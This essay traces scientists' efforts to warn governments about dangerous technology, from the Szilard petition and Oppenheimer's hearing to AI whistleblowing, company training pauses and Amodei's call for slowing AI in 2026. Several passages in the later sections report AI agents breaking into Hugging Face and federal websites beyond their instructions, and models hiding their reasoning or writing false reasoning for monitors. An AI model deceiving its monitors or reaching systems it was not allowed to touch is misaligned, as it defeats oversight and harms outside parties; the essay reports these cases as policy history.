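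Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. In the version of 17 July he dropped the passage about ruthlessness and conceded that, if Japan knew the terms and still refused, the United States might "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs". He also warned of a world in which rival powers had such bombs, and argued that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". He now asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had refused detailed public terms, and then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed, including Szilard, only 11 more than had signed the earlier version.

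The concessions made the petition much easier to satisfy. On 26 July the Allies set out surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which Japan did not accept. Ord criticises the declaration for not mentioning a new weapon, "unlike the warning Szilard had asked for", but the final petition had not asked for a warning about the bomb. Truman could have claimed to have met the petition's main condition without ever reading the petition. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, since they did not say whether Japan could keep its emperor.

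In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that scientists should go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against the bombing on moral grounds, however small their chance of influencing events. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protesting would have put their lives at risk. He thought that he and his colleagues risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

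On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell in London to ask what he and Szilard had discussed in 1943, because Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security" (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*). Groves found nothing he could use against Szilard. But after the war, officials sorted Szilard's co-signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and recorded when many of them had left the project. The signers may have had more to lose than Szilard had told them.

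Groves insisted that the petition go up the chain of command. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer under Groves, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, when Truman had not yet returned from Europe. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. (Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but Szilard had met Byrnes in May, before he drafted it.)

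At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, many people signed the petition before the army stopped it there. Officers called it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) gives the number of Oak Ridge signatures as 67, in addition to those from Chicago. Few workers across the project knew enough about what they were making to consider signing.

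### Teller's refusal and Oppenheimer's view of scientists

Szilard asked Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Teller did nothing. In his reply he admitted that he had joined the project because the problems interested him, and that a sense of duty alone could not have made him do it. He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, since countries at war would surely use any weapon decisive enough. He thought the only hope was to convince the public that another war would be fatal, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

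Teller also thought that having built the bomb by "accident" gave scientists no right to a say in its use. He believed the people as a whole should decide, and that scientists should help by getting the secrecy lifted. But the people could not decide about a bomb they had never heard of, so in July 1945 Teller's principle left the choice to a handful of officials. Szilard had concluded instead, in his covering letter, that the few who knew about the bomb had a greater duty to speak because the public did not know.

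Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views "at least in the main points" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *Martian perspectives*). Oppenheimer had told Teller that scientists knew too little about politics to apply pressure. He had just helped advise the government to use the bomb, so he did not object to scientists giving advice, but he seems to have thought they should give it when asked and then leave the decision alone. That is a reasonable rule for a government adviser, but the Interim Committee had asked only four scientists, and under that rule a physicist in Chicago who disagreed with them had no way to be heard.

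### Why the objections failed

The objections failed partly because they came late. The Interim Committee recommended bombing Japan on 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished its report, and Byers writes that historians believe Truman made his decision with Byrnes later that day. Project leaders had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. But Bohr had gone to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, and he had failed too.

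The scientists were late partly because the government had told them not to consider, discuss or suggest policy ideas. Bush gave this instruction in 1941, after Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking on the subject and the politicians spent so little time on it. He suggests that the government should have commissioned the scientists' advice and made clear that it could ignore the advice.

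The managers' control over how objections were passed on matters more, at least for the petition. Groves had his own reasons to want the bomb used. In March 1945 he had told the under secretary of war that backing away from using it would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Any objection then had to pass through him.

Franck's group got a slightly better hearing. Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy took the report to Washington on 12 June, but, by the museum's account, an aide falsely told them that Stimson was out of town. The condition Franck had set when he joined the project was not met. They left the report with a note from Compton, who complained that it gave too little weight to the lives an early end to the war would save. Byers suspects that Compton wanted to blunt the report's effect. Four days later, a panel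 that included Compton rejected the report's main proposal.

This was a poor way to treat a dissenting report, but its argument still reached decision-makers. The panel summarised the case for a demonstration fairly, and the Interim Committee considered the question again on 21 June. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says it is unclear how far the administration discussed the report itself. Krepon (2011) writes that Stimson and his advisers found its recommendations unpersuasive, which fits the record better than the idea that nobody in power knew the scientists' views.

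When Rabinowitch asked to publish the Franck Report in 1946, officials made him cut or change several passages, some of them purely political. They also blotted out a sentence in the original. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, eventually deciphered it and found that the scientists had feared other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany", though he is not quite sure of the word "nascent".

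The objectors had no agreed alternative. Franck's group wanted a demonstration but chose no site and had no plan for what to do if the bomb failed to explode. The Chicago scientists disagreed about where to hold one, and the petition did not mention a demonstration. Wellerstein notes that the project put great effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into working out how to use it to end the war without bloodshed. Teller came to regret this, and wrote in his memoirs that the scientists should have worked out the technical changes needed to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent them to Truman.

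Of the scientists' failures, the lack of a detailed plan for a demonstration was the easiest to avoid. A plan that specified a height, a place and a date would have forced the Interim Committee to reject something definite. Even that might not have satisfied Szilard, who said in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue. He said the United States should have negotiated, because threatening violence to end a war was "just as immoral" as using it.

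### Whether any advice could have changed the decision

Kutchesfahani (2020) writes in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* that the bombings might not have happened if the Truman administration had heeded Franck's group. That is almost true by definition. It is harder to say whether anyone could have persuaded officials who wanted to use the bomb.

In a study reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that to do so "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that scientists need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. One reader replied that Szilard and Bohr had far more influence than most scientists and failed because the task was so hard. Officials regarded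 them as experts on building the bomb but not on how it should be used.

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee, and in late June he urged the government to warn Japan before using the bomb. He did not change the decision either, which suggests that being a scientist was not the main obstacle. The four members of the Scientific Panel probably had the best chance of changing it, because the committee had asked them for an alternative. If they had proposed a practical one, Stimson would at least have had to explain why he rejected it.

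Historians also disagree about whether the bombings were needed. The Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered by then without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Byers infers that there was time to try a demonstration first. The survey's staff had hindsight, however, and the National Security Archive still lists as disputed how far the bombings caused the surrender and whether the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough. Byers leans towards the British physicist Patrick Blackett's view that the bombing was a move in power politics. If he was right, better advice on how to make Japan surrender would not have addressed what some officials wanted from the bomb.

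Franck's larger aim was to prevent an arms race, but the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the United States did. Von Hippel agrees that Hiroshima made the race start faster, since Stalin had not made his programme a high priority before then. He leaves open whether the race had to grow so large after Stalin died in 1953 and less paranoid leaders took over. But a demonstration on a desert island would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, and it could have slowed him only if he had trusted the American offer that came with it.

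## Warning from an official or company post, and what it costs

The scientists who objected to bombing Japan in 1945 had to send their views up to superiors who did not want them. But after the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The committee advised against it, and Truman overruled them. Oppenheimer kept advising the government, and in 1954 a security board used the committee's advice against him.

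### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October (Seaborg was in Europe). The General Advisory Committee (1949) called for more uranium and plutonium and for faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super.

Some of their reasons were technical. The bomb's deuterium would almost certainly need tritium to ignite it, and making tritium uses neutrons that could make plutonium instead. Each atom of either takes one neutron, and a plutonium atom is about 80 times heavier, so making a gram of tritium means forgoing about 80 grams of plutonium. Only a full explosion could show whether a design worked. The members still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

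Once a Super worked, its makers could increase its power without limit by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The destruction would grow more slowly than the energy. A blast fills a volume proportional to its energy *Y*, so its radius grows with the cube root of *Y*, and the area it flattens, *A*, grows with the square of the radius:

*A*(Super) / *A*(atomic bomb) = (*Y*(Super) / *Y*(atomic bomb))^(2/3)

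A bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy would therefore flatten about 20 to 100 times the area, the figures the majority gave. By the same rule, a thousand atomic bombs spread across many targets would destroy ten times as much as one Super with the same total energy. The Super's advantage was that one bomb could destroy a very large target, and the only such targets were big cities. The committee concluded that its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb.

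All eight opposed an all-out effort at that time, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

| | Majority statement | Minority statement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Oppenheimer | Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi |
| Proposal | Never produce the bomb, and so set an example of limits on war | Declare the bomb wrong in principle, and invite other nations to pledge not to build it |
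| If the Soviet Union went ahead | American work would not have deterred it, and atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation | Instruments would probably detect a Soviet test, and atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation |

Fermi and Rabi used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they left the government freer because their promise depended on the Soviet answer. Their plan was better than the majority's, which relied on the force of example, because it gave the Soviets something to accept or refuse and gave the United States a way to notice cheating.

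### Truman's decision

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, shows that the five commissioners could not agree either. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and go ahead if that failed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. Smyth thought it would be easier to reverse a decision to hold back than one to go ahead at full speed.

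Truman asked Acheson, now secretary of state, to study the question with Lilienthal and the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 they met him for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he ordered a much bigger effort.

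Acheson sent word to Oppenheimer and Conant that they should not resign or protest in public, and both stayed. The committee's report was secret. Its members had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but could not make it do so. As a result, when Truman announced his decision, most Americans did not know that the government's own advisers had opposed the bomb, or why. Much of the advice became public in 1954 with the transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing, and the government declassified nearly all of the report in 1974.

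Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a workable design, in which X-rays from a fission bomb would compress a separate store of fusion fuel before it ignited. Oppenheimer found the idea "technically so sweet" that he stopped opposing the programme. The majority had written that the bomb should never be produced, which does not sound like an objection to a particular design. Oppenheimer's change of mind suggests that technical doubts had mattered more than that wording implied.

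| Date | Country and test | Yield | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10.4 megatons | The two-stage design worked, in a device the size of a building |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, RDS-6s | 0.4 megatons | Layers of fusion fuel could boost a fission bomb small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States, Castle Bravo | 15 megatons | A two-stage bomb could use solid fuel |
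| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | The Soviet Union had a two-stage bomb |

The committee was right about American prospects, since the Mike test came three years after its report. The majority was too hopeful in thinking that the Soviet Union might well not have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The commissioners more accurately told Truman that the Russians could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans.

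### Whether restraint would have worked

Truman's defenders have good support from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov joined a group working on the problem in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, that nothing would have dissuaded them, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov had no reason to flatter either government. Soviet officials barred him from secret work in 1968, after his essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

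His account makes it hard to agree with *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, a Scientific American opinion piece by a member of Congress, that the United States "fired the starting gun" for the arms race. Both countries were already working on the hydrogen bomb, at least.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the committee's advice basically correct, even without assuming that Stalin would have reciprocated. He reasoned that if the United States had waited and the Soviet Union had gone ahead exactly as it did, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have alerted the Americans. They could then have built their own two-stage bomb not much later than the Soviets built theirs. Meanwhile they would have had a large stockpile of fission bombs, including a type that yielded 500 kilotons when tested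 in November 1952.

York's argument about military risk is convincing, but unlike Truman, he knew how long the Soviet programme took. York also leaves Dean's political worry largely unanswered. A president who had renounced the weapon would have had to explain a Soviet test to frightened voters and allies. The proposal from Fermi and Rabi would have caused a delay of a few months at most, and it would have shown whether Sakharov was right about Stalin.

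### Candour and arms limits

Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended in the summer of 1952, but he kept his clearance as a consultant. Acheson had already made him chairman of a State Department panel on disarmament, whose members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. The panel suggested postponing the Mike test and seeking an agreement that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Neither country could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and the other would detect the explosion, so a ban would need no inspectors. The administration went ahead with the Mike test three days before the presidential election.

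In January 1953 the panel gave its final report to the incoming Eisenhower administration. It recommended candour with Americans about roughly how many weapons each side had and what they could do, as well as better communication with Moscow. Oppenheimer made the case publicly that July in *Foreign Affairs*, though secrecy rules kept him from giving any numbers. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle" and argued that an American lead would mean little once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy American cities.

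Eisenhower liked the idea of candour, and his staff spent months drafting a speech about it. The speech he gave to the United Nations in December 1953 mostly proposed sharing nuclear material for peaceful uses. Oppenheimer influenced that speech, but before Eisenhower gave it, he had ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from atomic secrets.

### The security hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Strauss, who had lost the commissioners' vote in 1949, now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. He offered Oppenheimer the choice of giving up his clearance quietly or answering charges. Oppenheimer refused to give it up, because that would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve.

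The charges came in a letter from Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Of its 24 allegations, 23 concerned communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before and during the war. The most serious was about Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told Oppenheimer in early 1943 of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report it and then lied to army security officers about the details. Groves had known of this and kept him on. The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

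A three-man board heard the case in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's telephone calls with his lawyers. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed some of the questioning about 1949. Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear to the commissioners that its opposition could not be permanent. Robb read him the statement that the bomb should never be produced, and asked whether that opposed only a crash programme. "No," he answered. "It opposed the program." Robb then turned to Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous, and produced a letter that Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written beforehand. Seaborg wrote that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

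These were fair questions about whether Oppenheimer was a reliable witness, but they had little to do with whether he could keep a secret. An adviser who expected this kind of questioning would write more vaguely, which would make the advice less useful to a president.

Many of the witnesses at the hearing supported Oppenheimer. In the edited transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Dean, who had rejected Oppenheimer's advice in 1949, calls him "a man of complete integrity". Rabi thought the hearing was unnecessary, since "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Oppenheimer's contract as an adviser was due to expire at the end of June, so the government could have ended his advisory role by waiting a few weeks.

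Teller's testimony on 28 April did Oppenheimer the most damage. He said he thought Oppenheimer loyal, but had often found his actions confusing and would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When asked directly about the clearance, he said that if the question was wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. Teller had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb throughout those years, so he was treating a disagreement over policy as a reason for distrust.

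On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but they called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about his future role. Ward Evans dissented. The commission upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, a day before the contract ran out, with Smyth dissenting. The majority cited his associations and defects in his character, and said it was not judging his opinions on the bomb. Smyth and Strauss, the only commissioners left from 1949, had been on opposite sides then too.

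On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against Oppenheimer because the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance. The order cleared his record, but governments had already gone without his advice.

### Did the hearing silence other advisers?

Gray and Morgan gave later advisers a reason to be careful. They found Oppenheimer loyal but counted his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him, writing that the project would have gone faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. Bush had warned them during the hearing that Nichols's letter could be read as putting a man on trial for holding strong opinions.

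But several scientists who defended Oppenheimer stayed influential. Rabi, who had succeeded him as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, kept the post until 1956. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as advisers, including Rabi. Bethe, who also testified for Oppenheimer, led a government study of a nuclear test ban in 1958 and argued for a ban, which Teller opposed. Teller's testimony had supported the government's case against Oppenheimer, and he lost many friends over it.

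The hearing removed Oppenheimer as an adviser, and hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested. The evidence that it silenced others is weaker and comes mostly from recollections, since an official who never invites a critic, or a physicist who softens a memorandum, seldom leaves a record of it. The later careers of Rabi and Bethe show that the effect was limited, at least for people too eminent to ignore.

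### The right to warn

A researcher at an AI company usually has no security clearance to lose but may own shares worth far more than a salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of anyone who refused, including shares already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them. The company released former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

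On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, endorsed the letter along with Bengio and Russell. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

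They asked AI companies for four things. A company should not enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks. It should set up an anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It should let staff criticise it openly as long as they protect trade secrets. And it should not punish people who go public after other channels have failed. The last demand was the most controversial, because it leaves an employee to judge when a channel has failed. But if employees could never go public, managers could ignore an internal complaint without consequence, much as Groves held back Szilard's petition.

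Since then legislators have met some of these demands. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it. The main protection does not cover disclosures to the press. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may exclude contractors and engineers who discover a danger by chance.

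European law goes further. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It extends to contractors and former staff, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. It covers only breaches of the law, so it does not fully address the complaint in the 2024 letter. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which proposed federal protection for a wider group of AI workers than SB 53 covers.

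### What staff were saying in late 2026

Many insiders still prefer to speak anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were very hard to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

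OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Two dozen people cannot show how common these doubts are in companies with thousands of staff. A secret ballot like the one Daniels held in Chicago in 1945 could measure this and would be cheap to run.

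Others have warned under their own names. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government by September. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, on the choice facing his former colleagues. He said that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

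Senior staff can speak more freely than junior ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, signed the September paper on automated AI research with Hinton, though Stan notes that all its authors wrote in a personal capacity. Pachocki had already gone further under his own name. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He did not lose his access for this, and Altman praised his later proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

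### OpenAI's pauses

By then, OpenAI had slowed some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's own "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills.

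OpenAI used the pause to test its research systems and extend its monitoring. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that the new monitors are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and that they add about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work they monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its own training two weeks later.

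The second pause came in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the announcement, which came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and linked it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. By those dates, the pause began five days before OpenAI announced it.

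During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had not balanced this well enough against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is the clearest case so far of staff inside an AI company changing a product decision, whereas the 1949 committee could only advise.

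The pauses have drawn both praise and suspicion. Liu quotes readers who called the August pause marketing, and others who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell whether these suspicions were right, because OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. But the timing was poor for marketing, since investors were already unhappy that revenue had grown only 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while the operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion. The pauses were short and reversible, and they probably hurt OpenAI somewhat, though Altman expected the August one to affect only its more distant releases.

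### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went furthest of the executives. Early in 2026 he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". But on 12 September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that development could outpace people's ability to understand AI. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had also attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because studying the simple models of the time would have been like experimenting on bacteria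 to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour directly, so he expected an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and ABC News reports that the company offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for help.

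Support came within hours. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Less than three weeks later, Amodei and Musk signed an accord at the White House with Trump and the heads of other large technology companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies voluntarily promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. The executives had gained the audience that Szilard and Bohr struggled for, but the accord did not limit the speed of AI development.

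### Self-interest and influence from within

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set the terms. When the essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A coordinated slowdown could preserve the leading company's lead, and talk of enormous power can attract investors. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

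A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and the agents did break into Hugging Face. Self-interest is more likely to affect the remedy, for example by making an executive prefer rules that the company already meets, so it is more useful to ask what the person making a proposal would give up. A company gives up little by admitting evaluators unless they can report their findings to outsiders. It gives up more by holding back a finished model, and it could lose its position by slowing down while rivals carry on. Amodei made the slowdown itself depend largely on others joining in, so his essay was weaker evidence of sacrifice than a long pause by Anthropic alone would have been.

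Amodei defends building AI while warning about it on the grounds that Anthropic can influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's good safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies soon take an interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

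There is some evidence for this. Altman made the same promise about evaluators the same day, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. But while safety practices spread easily when they take little money or effort, faster models also spread easily, and rivals have a much stronger reason to copy them. Whether Anthropic has reduced the danger overall depends on how much later the same capabilities would have arrived without it, and nobody has measured that.

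Oppenheimer also believed he could do more good inside, but he had no financial stake in the hydrogen bomb and no authority to stop it. Amodei has a fortune at stake and the power to halt training at one of the leading companies, so people can judge him by his decisions as well as his advice. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be easier to trust if the company told its evaluators in advance which findings would make it stop.

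## Warning the public

Oppenheimer and Amodei tried to influence a dangerous technology from the inside, while Joseph Rotblat and Geoffrey Hinton left. Rotblat quit the Manhattan Project in December 1944, and security officers forbade him to tell even his colleagues why. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

### Rotblat leaves in silence

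Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, thought the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. After forty years, Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. But the remark is believable, because Groves testified at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the bomb project. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home.

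The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file of claims that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented some of the conversations in it, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat keep his reason for leaving to himself. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. While Rotblat was on his way to the ship, a box with all his research notes and letters vanished from a train, and he never got it back.

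Rotblat gained control over how people would use his work and spent the rest of his career on medical physics, but he warned nobody by leaving. He found that other scientists had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. Most were content to let others decide. An open resignation would probably not have persuaded the curious, but it might have encouraged those who agreed with him and were afraid to act alone.

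After the war Joseph Rotblat could speak publicly, and he helped to found a British association of atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War that he had helped to start.

### Hinton and the "normal excuse"

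Hinton had been at Google for more than ten years when he resigned at 75. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted responsibly. By resigning, he gave up his access to Google's unreleased models and any say in what the company did with them. But nobody could then accuse him of speaking for an employer, and his resignation made news around the world.

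Hinton also said that he regretted some of his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. The historical record mostly supports this. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and LeCun worked out his own version in the 1980s. Without Hinton, the same advances might have come a few years later, but that delay could have mattered if other people had used it to work on safety.

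People about to start dangerous work can also use this excuse, by saying that a rival will do it if they don't. Rotblat could have used it to justify staying, since the bomb would have been ready at about the same time without him. But he left because he wanted to take responsibility for his own part in the work.

### The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1947

After the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence, the Chicago scientists who had failed to reach Truman took their warnings to the public. Hyman Goldsmith and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The Doomsday Clock first appeared on its cover in June 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight.

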